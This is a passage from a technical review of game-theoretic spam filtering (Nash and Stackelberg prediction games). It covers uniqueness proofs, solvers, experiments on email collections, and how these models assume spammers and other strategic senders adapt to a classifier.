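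where $\ell'_L$ and $\ell'_A$ are the slopes of the two players' losses as the score changes, and $\ell''$ is the curvature of both losses. The first term is a perfect square, and so never negative, only because the two curvatures are equal. The other three terms are positive together if $4\rho_L\rho_A>(\ell'_L+\ell'_A)^2$.

For a spam email, the learner wants a higher score and the adversary a lower one. Their slopes have opposite signs, and the sum lies between $-1$ and 1. For a legitimate email both want a low score, so the slopes add up, to almost 2 at most. A product $\rho_L\rho_A$ of at least 1 is therefore always enough for one email. With $n$ emails, Brückner and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if

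$$\rho_L\,\rho_A\ \ge\ n\sum_{i=1}^n c_id_i.$$

If every email has weight $1/n$ for both players, the right side is 1, and the condition becomes $\rho_L\ge1/\rho_A$. For $\rho_A=8$, $\rho_L$ must be at least 0.125. With 400 emails, this corresponds to $\lambda=50$ in the SVM formula at the start, which sums the losses instead of averaging them. If the adversary's penalty for changing emails is much smaller, say $\rho_A=0.5$, then $\rho_L$ must be at least 2. In the example with three equilibria, $\rho_L\rho_A$ is only 0.01.

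Unequal weights can raise the requirement sharply. If both players put half their weight on the same email out of 400 and spread the rest evenly over the others, the product of their parameters must be at least about 100. If the adversary's parameter is 8, the learner's must then be at least about 12.5.

Brückner and colleagues defend the bound by arguing that the learner should regularize strongly anyway if future mail may differ a lot from the training mail. They call the equal-curvature condition a crucial restriction. The two players can satisfy it by using mirror images of the same loss, as with the logistic loss above. The players' goals can still differ through the weights $c_i$ and $d_i$.

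### The error in the 2009 proof

The 2009 paper claimed that the equilibrium is unique under much weaker conditions. It required convex losses that slope in opposite directions and strictly convex penalties, and it set no lower limit on the two regularization parameters. Brückner and colleagues report in an August 2011 preprint that Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof in 2010. Kanzow became a co-author of the corrected version.

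The old proof split the matrix of derivatives of $g$ into parts and computed eigenvalues, none of which was negative. It concluded that $v\cdot Mv>0$ for every step $v$, where $M$ is the whole matrix. For a symmetric matrix, positive eigenvalues do guarantee this. But the matrix of a game is usually not symmetric, because the players minimize different functions. For example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

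has eigenvalues 0 and 4, but $v=(2,-1)$ gives $v\cdot Mv=-1$. One part of the 2009 matrix has exactly this form when the adversary's loss, after weighting, curves three times as much as the learner's. The condition of equal curvature in the new theorem repairs this part.

Adding the parts is a further problem. Both of the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

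have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and $-2$.

The 2009 theorem's claim that the equilibrium is unique is false, although Brückner and colleagues say only that it is now unproven. The game with one spam email has three equilibria, yet it satisfies every condition of the theorem. The provider's loss falls as the score rises, the spammer's loss rises, both losses are convex and both penalties are strictly convex. Uniqueness therefore requires a bound on the regularization or some other extra condition.

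### Computing the equilibrium

The first of the two solvers measures how far a pair of choices is from equilibrium by adding up how much each player could lower their loss by switching to their best reply while the other stays put. This total is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the solver minimizes it. In each round it computes both best replies and moves towards them, trying the full step first, then a fifth of it, then a twenty-fifth, and so on until the total falls by enough.

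Without the shorter steps, the players can diverge. Suppose the learner's best reply is to copy the adversary's number, and the adversary's best reply is 1 minus twice the learner's number. The equilibrium is $(\frac13,\frac13)$, with the learner's number first. If they start at $(0,1)$ and simultaneously jump to their best replies, they go to $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, and then keep moving further away. If they go only halfway to their best replies each time, they converge to the equilibrium.

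The second solver needs only the slopes of the costs. If each player simply moves downhill along the slope of its own cost, the two can circle around the equilibrium or spiral away from it. For example, if the learner chooses $w$ to minimize $wx$ and the adversary chooses $x$ to minimize $-wx$, the equilibrium is $(0,0)$, but a step of size 0.5 from $(1,0)$ leads to $(1,0.5)$, which is further away. The extragradient method treats $(1,0.5)$ as a trial point, computes the slopes there, and uses them for the real step from $(1,0)$. That step ends at $(0.75,0.5)$, which is closer to the equilibrium than $(1,0)$.

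The first solver usually needs few rounds but solves several optimization problems in each. The second does little computation per round but often needs thousands of rounds. Both are much slower than ordinary training.

The adversary also has many variables to choose, one for every word in every email. Brückner and colleagues reduce the number of variables by assuming that $w$ and all the altered emails are weighted sums of the training emails. With 400 training emails, 400 numbers then describe each email, however many words there are. The same assumption allows the use of kernels. It also prevents the adversary from adding a word that none of the training emails contains.

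With the logistic loss, the game gives Nash logistic regression. Every email then has some loss, so every email affects the weights. The hinge loss would ignore the easy ones, as the SVM does, but it has a corner where the second derivative does not exist. Brückner and colleagues replace it with a smooth "trigonometric" loss, which for a margin $m$ and a fixed $s>0$ is

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}-m&\text{if } m<-s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-m}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\dfrac{\pi m}{2s}&\text{if } -s\le m\le s,\\[4pt] 0&\text{if } m>s.\end{cases}$$

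With $s=1$, the loss is 0 at a margin of 1.5, 0.18 at a margin of 0 and 2 at a margin of $-2$. The game with this loss is the Nash SVM. Its equilibrium is unique if the product of the two parameters is greater than the bound.

### The four email collections

Brückner and colleagues tested both models on four collections of email, sorted by date:

| Collection | Emails | Distinct terms | Period | Source |
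|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 | An email service provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The researchers' own mail and newsletters |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 | A public benchmark for spam filters |

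Between 65% and 77% of the emails in each collection are spam. The features record only whether a term occurs in an email, and they exclude terms that occur only once in the collection. In most experiments, the researchers trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection.

They measured accuracy by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of spam that the filter catches and the share of blocked mail that is spam. If the filter catches 90% of the spam and 98% of what it blocks is spam, the F-measure is 0.938. A filter that blocks everything scores 0.67 if half the mail is spam, and 0.79 if 65% is. The measure counts a blocked legitimate email and a missed spam email as equally bad, which is an odd choice for a model that starts from a provider's wish to block almost no legitimate mail.

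### Runs that break the bound

The first experiment tested whether the solvers find the same equilibrium from different starting points. Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails from the provider's collection ten times and ran both solvers from random starts, with adversary parameters from 1 to 64. When the learner's parameter was at least $1/\rho_A$, the two solvers always reached the same solution, up to rounding error. They still did so when it was two or four times too small. When it was smaller still, some runs did not converge and others headed for different equilibria. (The text gives the two largest violations as factors of 8 and 16, but the labels on the plots give 16 and 64.)

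The bound is thus sufficient but stricter than necessary, partly because the proof allows for a slope sum of 2 on every email. Only legitimate emails can come close to that, and the limit for spam is 1. If half the emails are spam, a product of 0.625 is enough by the same argument.

### A simulated attack

To measure the Nash filter's gain against the opponent it expects, Brückner and colleagues simulated that opponent, because they could not know whether real spammers play an equilibrium. The learner trained on a sample of 400 emails. The simulated adversary took another sample of 400, computed the equilibrium for it, and altered those emails accordingly. The table shows average F-measures over 100 repetitions.

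| Collection | Logistic regression, no attack | Logistic regression, attack | Nash logistic regression, no attack | Nash logistic regression, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better under attack on all four collections. The Nash SVM also beat the ordinary SVM under attack on all four, for example by 0.939 to 0.928 on the provider's mail.

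On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses 0.033 when there is no attack and gains 0.013 under attack, so its average is higher only if more than about 72% of batches contain the attack. On the mailing lists, where it loses only 0.003 without an attack, the break-even point is about 14%.

The test also favours the Nash filter, because the simulated adversary has exactly the cost function that the filter assumed. It may overstate the performance of ordinary logistic regression too, because the adversary's changes are the best reply to an equilibrium filter. A spammer who had studied the logistic regression filter itself could probably do it more harm.

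In the experiments on the provider's collection, the equilibrium adversary in the game with logistic loss added an average of 22.5 words to each spam email and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 to each legitimate email and deleted 1.0. Legitimate mail changes little because the adversary's cost gives him little to gain from altering mail that already gets through, not because the model explicitly assumes that honest senders rarely rewrite their mail to please a filter. These counts add up fractions of words, so an average spam email need not have about 50 visible edits.

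Brückner and colleagues also plotted the number of changes against $\rho_A$, with the learner's parameter fixed at 0.0025, or one divided by the number of training emails. At $\rho_A=8$, the product of the two parameters is 0.02, a fiftieth of what the uniqueness theorem requires. They do not list the learner's parameters for the accuracy results, so it isn't clear whether those runs met the bound.

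### Real later mail

In the other main test, which had no simulated opponent, Brückner and colleagues trained the filters on old mail and compared them on later mail, divided into 20 consecutive periods. They trained each type of filter 20 times on different samples and counted a win in a period when the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table below lists the Nash models' wins and losses; the other comparisons showed no significant difference. The last column is FDROP with up to 25 words deleted from each spam email.

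| | Logistic regression | Ordinary SVM | SVM against deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 59 to 5 | 57 to 8 | 57 to 5 |
| Nash SVM | 71 to 2 | 65 to 2 | 57 to 3 |

The Nash SVM beat Nash logistic regression 30 times and lost 22 times. The SVM against deletion did no better than the ordinary SVM, with 20 wins and 30 losses. (The text of the paper nevertheless ranks it above the ordinary SVM.)

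The test on later mail is better evidence than the simulated attack, because real senders wrote that mail without having seen the model's cost functions. But they had not seen the Nash filters either. Spammers were adapting to whatever filters were in use at the time, and legitimate mail was changing for other reasons. The test therefore shows that the Nash filters performed better as mail changed over several years, but not whether this was because the game describes spammers well. Brückner and colleagues had to fix the adversary's parameter at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, because recent mail gave almost no information about it.

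The advantage was largest on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007 all the methods did about equally well, which Brückner and colleagues attribute to the short period it covers. The delivery dates in that collection may be another reason for caution. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer refused to use a standard TREC collection because its spam had fabricated dates, and the later paper does not discuss whether the same is true of TREC 2007.

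The Nash filters' lead over the ordinary methods also depended on the size of the training sample. Brückner and colleagues varied it from 50 to 3,200 emails on the provider's mail. The lead was clear for small samples but narrowed as the samples grew, and the researchers conclude that the game is most useful for small to medium samples. The result is therefore less encouraging for a large provider, which has millions of emails to train on, than the win counts suggest.

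### Do separate costs help?

The 2012 experiments hardly test whether it helps to give the adversary his own cost function, because every email has the same weight for both players. The 2009 paper comes closer. It compares the Nash model with a game in which the adversary's loss is exactly the negative of the learner's, though he still pays for moving the data. Brückner and Scheffer proved that if such a game has a unique equilibrium, it solves the min-max problem

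$$\min_w\ \max_{\tilde x}\ \bigl[\text{learner's loss}+\text{penalty on } w-\text{price of moving the data}\bigr].$$

The Nash and min-max models were trained on 200 old emails at a time and tested on later mail, from one collection of 65,000 public emails and another of 40,000 private ones. With equal weights, the min-max model did slightly better than the Nash model on the public mail, and the two did not differ significantly on the private mail. Both beat the ordinary SVM and logistic regression.

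Brückner and Scheffer then gave the players different interests. An email provider can delete the spam it detects after a while but has to store everything else, so they weighted each email in the learner's cost by its file size. The spammer's cost counted every spam email equally and ignored legitimate mail. They measured how much storage each filter needed to deliver a given share of the legitimate mail. The Nash model needed the least for almost every share, often by several standard errors. Logistic regression and the SVM improved when they used the file sizes too, but generally still needed more storage than the Nash model. The min-max model cannot represent two sets of weights and did worse.

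## Stackelberg prediction games

In the Nash game, spammers write their next campaign without seeing the filter, but real spammers can send test messages and learn from the ones that get through. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper therefore has the players move in sequence. The learner commits to its weights $w$, then the adversary sees them and alters the emails to minimize its own cost function. Both cost functions are the same as in the Nash game. The learner predicts the adversary's best reply to each possible filter and picks the filter that minimizes the learner's cost function given that reply.

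In the one-email game with three Nash equilibria, committing first helps the learner. The last row gives the solution when the provider moves first.

| | Filter's weight | Feature after the change | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Nash equilibrium | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| Third Nash equilibrium | 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.027 | 6.7 |
| Provider commits first | 0.49 | 9.20 | 0.023 | 5.6 |

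In the Nash game, the provider takes the altered email as given, so it raises the weight until the email is safely caught. A provider that moves first knows that a larger weight leads to a larger change in the email, so it stops raising it sooner, and both players end up better off.

If the adversary has only one best reply to each filter, the learner never does worse by committing first than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always announce its equilibrium weights and the adversary would then make his equilibrium move. It also doesn't matter how many Nash equilibria there are, because the adversary doesn't have to guess which one the learner chose. The assumptions about costs are the same as in the Nash game, but, as Brückner notes in his thesis, the adversary must also have full access to the filter.

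### Why the two-level problem is hard

The learner solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\tilde x\in R(w)}\ \sum_i c_i\,\ell(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $R(w)$ contains the adversary's best replies to $w$. If several replies cost him the same, the learner prepares for the one that hurts it most. A worst-case model would take the maximum over every allowed change, including those that do the adversary no good.

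This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with another one among its constraints. Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Most of the difficulty comes from limits on what the adversary can do. Suppose a spam email contains one copy of a word with weight $w$, the spammer's loss equals the score, and $\rho_A=1$. His best reply is to lower the count to $1-w$, which gives a score of $w(1-w)$. A count can't fall below zero, so for weights above 1 he removes the word and the score stays at 0. This puts a kink in the score at $w=1$. If he can only keep the word or delete it, he deletes it as soon as $w$ passes 0.5, and the score jumps from 0.5 to 0. With many words and emails, there are many such kinks and jumps, and gradient-based methods get stuck on them.

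The usual approach replaces the adversary's problem with the conditions that hold at its optimum, then relaxes those conditions. According to Brückner and Scheffer, such methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

### One number for each email

Brückner and Scheffer removed the limits. They let the adversary move an email to any point in the feature space, and required his loss $\ell_A$ to be convex and smooth. For email $i$ he then minimizes

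$$d_i\,\ell_A(w\cdot\tilde x_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

His best reply has the same form as in the Nash game:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\tau_iw,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,d_i}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\bigl(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2\bigr).$$

He moves the email along $w$ because any sideways movement would add to his cost without changing the score. A single number $\tau_i$ therefore describes his reply, and the new score is $w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$. For 400 emails from the provider's collection, with its 541,713 terms, 400 numbers replace about 217 million altered feature values. The learner's problem becomes

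$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \sum_i c_i\,\ell\bigl(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\bigr)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

with the equation for each $\tau_i$ as a constraint. It has only one level and no kinks if the losses are smooth. It also works with kernels, because $\|w\|^2$ and the scores depend only on inner products between training emails.

The problem is generally not convex, so a standard solver finds a local optimum, which may not be the Stackelberg equilibrium. The unrestricted feature space is also unrealistic for email. In the one-word example, a weight of 2 leads the spammer to send an email with minus one copy of the word, for a score of $-2$. A Gaussian kernel has the same flaw, because a step along $w$ usually leads to a point that no email can produce. The 2011 paper calls the new problem a special case of the bilevel program, while Brückner more accurately calls it a relaxed version.

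### An adversary who wants every score to be low

The simplest of the three versions gives the adversary the linear loss $\ell_A(z)=z$, so he gains equally from every reduction in the score. With equal weights on all emails, $\tau_i=-1/\rho_A$ for each of them, and every score falls by

$$\kappa=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_A}.$$

If the learner uses the hinge loss, a spam email must have a margin of at least $1+\kappa$ before the change to avoid a loss afterward, while a legitimate email needs only $1-\kappa$. With $\|w\|^2=2$ and $\rho_A=8$, $\kappa$ is 0.25, so the required margins are 1.25 for spam and 0.75 for legitimate email. Brückner and Scheffer identify this as an SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor published in 2003 for classifying Chinese documents. As $\rho_A$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks to zero and the model approaches an ordinary SVM.

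Their explanation is that spam varies a lot and needs a larger margin, while legitimate mail hardly changes. The formula doesn't support the claim about legitimate mail, because under the linear loss the adversary moves every email by the same distance, $\|w\|/\rho_A$, which is 0.18 here. Legitimate mail gets a smaller margin because the model assumes that honest senders rewrite their mail to get through the filter. If they didn't, their mail would need a margin of 1.

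This can lead to odd filters. Take a single legitimate email that contains one copy of a word, with $\rho_A=1$ and $\rho_L=0.1$. The best weight is $-0.62$, which marks the word as innocent. A weight of 1.62 is also a local optimum, but it gives the email a score of 1.62 and blocks it. The training loss there is zero because, under the model's assumptions, the sender lowers the count to $-0.62$, which brings the score down to $-1$. A larger $\|w\|$ makes the constraint for legitimate mail easier to satisfy, as in Bi and Zhang's model of favourable noise, and the constraint makes the problem nonconvex for the same reason.

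Under the linear loss, every score falls by $\kappa$, so if the filter has an unpenalized offset $b$, the learner can cancel the fall by raising $b$ by the same amount. The filter's weights are then exactly those of an ordinary SVM, and it differs only in blocking mail more readily. Brückner and Scheffer used filters without an offset, for which the weights do change.

### An adversary who wants the filter to fail

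In the worst-case version, the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, with the same weight on each email. He pushes spam towards legitimate mail and legitimate mail towards spam. The negative of a convex loss is not convex unless it is linear, so the reduction to one number per email no longer applies. Instead, the adversary solves a separate problem for each email:

$$\max_{\tilde x_i}\ c_i\,\ell(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,y_i)-\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

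Brückner and Scheffer replace the distance penalty with a distance limit. With the hinge loss, this gives Teo and colleagues' SVM for invariances, where the allowed transformations are all moves within a ball around the email. If the limit is 0.18, the distance in the linear example, the adversary can lower the margin of either class by 0.25, so spam and legitimate mail both need a margin of 1.25.

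A penalty and a limit are not interchangeable during training. With a penalty, the distance the adversary is willing to move an email grows with the weights, from 0.18 when $\|w\|^2=2$ to 0.35 when $\|w\|^2=8$, whereas with a limit it stays the same. A given limit therefore matches a given penalty only at one value of $\|w\|$.

Brückner points out that the worst-case version is also not a zero-sum game unless both regularization parameters are zero. Otherwise, each player's objective includes a penalty that is not a gain for the other.

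### An adversary who ignores mail that already gets through

The third version gives the adversary the logistic loss, as in Nash logistic regression, so he mostly leaves legitimate mail alone. With $\|w\|^2=2$ and $\rho_A=8$ again, his reply has these effects:

| Score before the change | Fall in score, linear loss | Fall in score, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

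This describes honest senders better, but $\tau_i$ now depends on the score after the change, which depends on $\tau_i$. No simple formula gives $\tau_i$, so a general solver has to find the weights and all the $\tau_i$ together. One option is sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a quadratic approximation of the problem. Brückner and Scheffer used Ipopt, an interior-point solver.

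They also counted the words that the adversary changes in this version. At $\rho_A=4$, he adds 14.6 words to the average spam email and deletes 17.6, but adds only 1.4 to a legitimate email and deletes 1.6. At $\rho_A=1024$, he makes fewer than two changes to a spam email and none to legitimate mail. The paper describes the number of changes as inversely proportional to $\rho_A$, but a 256-fold increase in $\rho_A$ cuts the changes to spam only about 19-fold. A likely reason is that the learner chooses smaller weights when $\rho_A$ is small, as in the one-email game, which gives the adversary less reason to change words.

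### Results on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared the methods as in the Nash experiments, on later mail from the same four collections. The learner used the logistic loss in all three Stackelberg versions. Each cell shows in how many of the 80 periods the Stackelberg filter was significantly better, then in how many it was significantly worse.

| Adversary's loss | Ordinary SVM | Logistic regression | SVM for invariances | Nash logistic regression |
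|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 50 to 8 | 29 to 0 | 10 to 39 | 2 to 57 |
| Linear | 54 to 6 | 48 to 6 | 23 to 20 | 17 to 33 |
| Logistic | 69 to 6 | 57 to 5 | 30 to 18 | 16 to 14 |

The logistic version was the best of the three, beating the linear version 23 to 10 and the worst-case version 48 to 9. It performed about the same as Nash logistic regression, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods. So on these data, it made little difference whether the model assumed that the spammer sees the filter before acting. The experiment does not show which order of moves is more realistic, because the people who sent the mail never saw either filter.

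The assumption about the spammer's goal mattered much more. The worst-case version lost to Nash logistic regression 57 to 2 and to the linear version 46 to 17. It still beat the ordinary SVM and logistic regression, which ignore the adversary, but assuming that the spammer only wants to do harm reduced its accuracy. One plausible reason is that it wastes margin guarding against newsletters and personal messages disguised as spam, which no honest sender would write.

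Zero-sum models can still do well on spam. The SVM for invariances, also a worst-case model, beat the worst-case Stackelberg filter 39 to 10 and nearly matched the linear version. Its adversary rescales a limited number of features, while the Stackelberg adversary can shift every feature a little. In the 2009 experiments, a min-max model did as well as the Nash model when both players weighted all emails equally. The set of changes that a worst-case model allows may therefore matter as much as the assumption that the adversary is out to do harm. The worst-case problem may also be harder to solve well, since its inner maximization can have several solutions.

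The win counts against the older methods differ between the 2011 paper and the thesis published a year later. Logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6 in the paper, but the SVM beat logistic regression 40 to 2 in the thesis, on the same collections. The worst-case Stackelberg filter lost to the SVM for invariances 39 to 10 in the paper but beat it 36 to 24 in the thesis, where the SVM for invariances guarded against deleted words instead of rescaled ones. The logistic Stackelberg filter did well in both, with 63 wins and 5 losses against the SVM in the thesis. The three Stackelberg versions have the same results against each other in both publications, so the baselines changed. The corresponding thesis table omits the Nash filters, so the 57 to 2 and 16 to 14 results come from the 2011 paper alone.

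The linear version may have succeeded because of a difference in class proportions rather than because of the game. Half of the training samples were spam, but spam made up a larger share of the collections. With this mismatch, a filter that blocks mail more readily would score higher on the F-measure even if the game contributed nothing, and the linear loss pushes the filter in that direction. The comparison does not include an ordinary SVM or logistic regression with a lower threshold, which would have tested this explanation.

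### People who game a decision

Later work applied leader-follower models of classification to people who try to influence decisions about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change his features, at a cost, to get a favourable answer. The change does not affect whether he deserves that answer, and Jury wants to give the answer that is correct for Contestant's original features.

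Suppose a school wants to admit applicants whose test score would be at least 60 without coaching. Coaching raises a score by one point for every 10 hours and teaches nothing useful, and an applicant will spend up to 100 hours to get in. If the school announces a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts with at least 50 gets in. With a cutoff of 70, exactly the right applicants get in, because those who start below 60 would need more than 100 hours of coaching. But an applicant who starts at 60 now has to spend 100 hours on useless coaching.

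The school raises its cutoff by as many points as applicants will gain through gaming, much as the linear Stackelberg model gives spam an extra margin of $\kappa$. Here, though, Contestant gains nothing from a higher score that still fails, so only applicants who start between 60 and 70 pay for coaching, and they buy just enough to pass, like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer. The decision jumps from no to yes at the cutoff, so the smooth reformulation does not apply. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard for general cost functions, and gave an efficient, nearly optimal method for a restricted class of them.

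### Exact solutions for least squares

Brückner and Scheffer's formulation guarantees only a local optimum, but one version of the game has a global solution that a computer can find quickly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, credit Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding with the first such method, in 2020. The learner predicts a number $y_i$, such as the quality of a wine, and the data provider wants the prediction to be some other number $z_i$. After seeing $w$, he chooses $\tilde x_i$ to minimize

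$$(w\cdot\tilde x_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

He again moves each example along $w$, but with squared losses the prediction after his change has a simple formula:

$$\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

After manipulation, the prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction, with weight 1, and the one the producer wants, with weight $\alpha$. If the honest prediction for a wine is 5, the producer wants 6 and $\alpha=2$, the prediction becomes $(5+12)/3=5.67$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the predictor easier to manipulate, and $\alpha$ is the same for every example.

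The learner minimizes the total squared difference between these averages and the true values $y_i$. The problem is not convex, but apart from the single number $\alpha$ it is ordinary least squares. Bishop and colleagues searched for the lowest achievable loss by repeatedly halving an interval, solving a semidefinite program at each step, about 30 in all. Wang and colleagues looked for the largest number $\mu$ that the loss never falls below. Multiplying by $(1+\alpha)^2$ turns this into a problem about quadratic functions, which the S-lemma converts to a single semidefinite program. They then simplified it to a second-order cone program.

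They report that the final version is more than 20,000 times faster than the 2020 method, taking 0.37 seconds instead of 7,496 in a test with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. The 0.37 seconds exclude a matrix decomposition that the method needs first, which takes another 0.41 seconds. Including the decomposition, the method is about 9,700 times faster.

*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) removes the decomposition by changing the unknowns to

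$$u=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad v=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

These satisfy $\|u\|^2+v^2=1$, and the manipulated prediction becomes $\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}u\cdot x_i+\frac{1+v}{2}z_i$, which is linear in $u$ and $v$. In the wine example $v=\frac13$, so $z_i$ again gets two thirds of the weight. The game is now a least-squares problem on the unit sphere, and the solver only needs to multiply the data matrix by vectors, which is fast when most of the matrix's entries are zero.

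Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the same spherical problem with two copies of the unknowns. One copy minimizes the squared error without regard to the sphere, the other is rescaled to length 1, and a penalty keeps the two close. Each update of the first copy solves a linear system with the same matrix, so the algorithm factorizes it only once. On sparse artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, the algorithm took 0.68 seconds, while the best earlier iterative solver took 1.35 seconds and the cone program took 342 seconds. With 90,000 examples, the earlier iterative solver was about three times faster than the new one.

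Wei and colleagues' claim of global optimality has a gap. They show that their algorithm approaches a point where no small step along the sphere improves the loss to first order, and then treat every such point as the global minimum. But on the unit circle, for example, $r_1^2+2r_2^2$ has such a point at $(0,1)$, where it equals 2, while its minimum is 1. In their tests on real data, however, the final loss matched that of the cone program to within about one part in 10,000.

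These solvers cover linear regression, and they still let the provider move an example anywhere in the feature space. The experiments also use invented goals for the provider. In the wine tests of Wang and colleagues, a "modest" producer wants every wine rated below 6 to get a 6, and a "severe" one wants an 8. The exact methods had the lowest error in these tests, ahead of ridge regression and the 2011 formulation, but the simulated producer behaved as the model assumes.

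## Testing the assumptions about the adversary

Most of the experiments so far used either a simulated opponent who behaves exactly as the filter assumes, or real mail whose senders had never encountered the filter. Neither can show whether real opponents behave as the models assume. The table lists what the main models from before 2013 assume about the adversary. Lowd and Meek's model describes only an attack, and the others are defences.

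| Model | What he wants | What limits his changes | What he knows about the filter | What he can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded errors and transformations (Shivaswamy and colleagues, Teo and colleagues) | The greatest loss for the learner | A fixed set of changes | Everything | Any point in the set |
| Feature deletion (Globerson and Roweis, Dekel and colleagues) | The greatest loss for the learner | The number or total value of deleted features | Everything | Inputs with features missing |
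| Zhou and colleagues | The greatest loss, through malicious examples only | A range for each feature | Everything | Any values in the range, including fractions of words |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Profit from delivered spam | A price for each change | Everything, but he expects ordinary naive Bayes | Whole-word changes |
| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues | Profit from objects that pass | Profit falls as the object changes | How the learner will retrain | Whatever a chosen family of transformations allows |
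| Lowd and Meek | The cheapest message that passes | A price for each feature | Only whether a test message passes | Whole-word changes, or any values for continuous features |
| Nash game (Brückner and colleagues) | Low scores for all mail | Squared distance | The learner's cost function | Any point in the feature space, up to a length limit |
| Stackelberg game (Brückner and Scheffer) | Low scores, or the greatest loss | Squared distance | The filter itself | Any point in the feature space |

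### What the adversary wants

The email results are evidence against the zero-sum assumption, but they are not decisive. The worst-case Stackelberg filter performed much worse than the Nash filter, but the 2009 min-max filter did not, and separate payoffs helped most clearly when the provider had storage costs. In the later experiments, Brückner and Scheffer's group had no information about such costs and went back to equal weights.

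Both prediction games also merge all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. Brückner and colleagues concede that a blocked message may harm some of these senders much more than others. The games also give a newsletter publisher and the owner of a network of hijacked computers the same penalty for changing a word. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) instead model a separate adversary for each malicious training email, and assume that email is the message the adversary would most like to send.

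The assumption that training data shows what the adversary would write without a filter is doubtful for spam. The spam in any collection comes from people who were already avoiding filters, so an email that says "pr1ze" is probably not what its author would have written otherwise. The two prediction games have the same weakness, because they penalize changes relative to the recorded email.

### What a change costs

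Lowd and Meek add up a price for each feature:

$$a(x)=\sum_j a_j\,|x_j-x^A_j|,$$

where $x^A$ is the message with the best sales pitch and $a_j$ is the price of changing feature $j$ by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high price. This cost and the squared distance of the prediction games lead to quite different attacks. Suppose the weights are $(3,4)$ and the spammer has to lower the score by 5:

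| Cost of a change | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | Lower the features by 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Equal prices per unit | Lower only the second feature, by 1.25 |
| Second feature twice as expensive | Lower only the first feature, by 1.67 |

If each feature has a fixed price per unit of change and features are continuous, the spammer changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. With squared distance, he changes every feature with a nonzero weight, because very small changes add almost nothing to the distance. Changing 100 equally weighted words by a tenth each gives the same squared distance as changing one word by a whole unit, but lowers the score ten times as much. No real spammer can change a tenth of a word, so in this respect squared distance makes the adversary too strong.

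In another respect, both distance costs make the adversary too weak. A spammer can replace "money" with "cash", or "clearance" with "claerance", and keep nearly the same sales pitch. Lowd and Meek's cost, with all words weighted equally, is 2 for each such swap, because one word is removed and another added. Li and Vorobeychik group words that can stand in for each other and assign no cost to swaps within a group. This understates the spammer's cost, because misspellings put off some customers, but it accounts for substitution, which the distance costs miss. When they simulated attacks on filters trained on the Enron email collection, the attacks had much lower costs under the new formula, and the gap widened as the groups grew.

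### Estimating the price from mail

Even if squared distance were the right form of penalty, the learner would still need a value for $\rho_A$, the adversary's penalty per unit. This value largely determines how many words the adversary changes.

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_A$ from email data. They trained Nash filters on 400 of the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection and tuned both players' parameters on 400 of the next 2,000. They reasoned that spammers would have changed their messages somewhat between the two periods, so they should be able to use the best value of $\rho_A$ to estimate how much change to expect. They compared the result with performance on all the later emails and repeated the experiment ten times.

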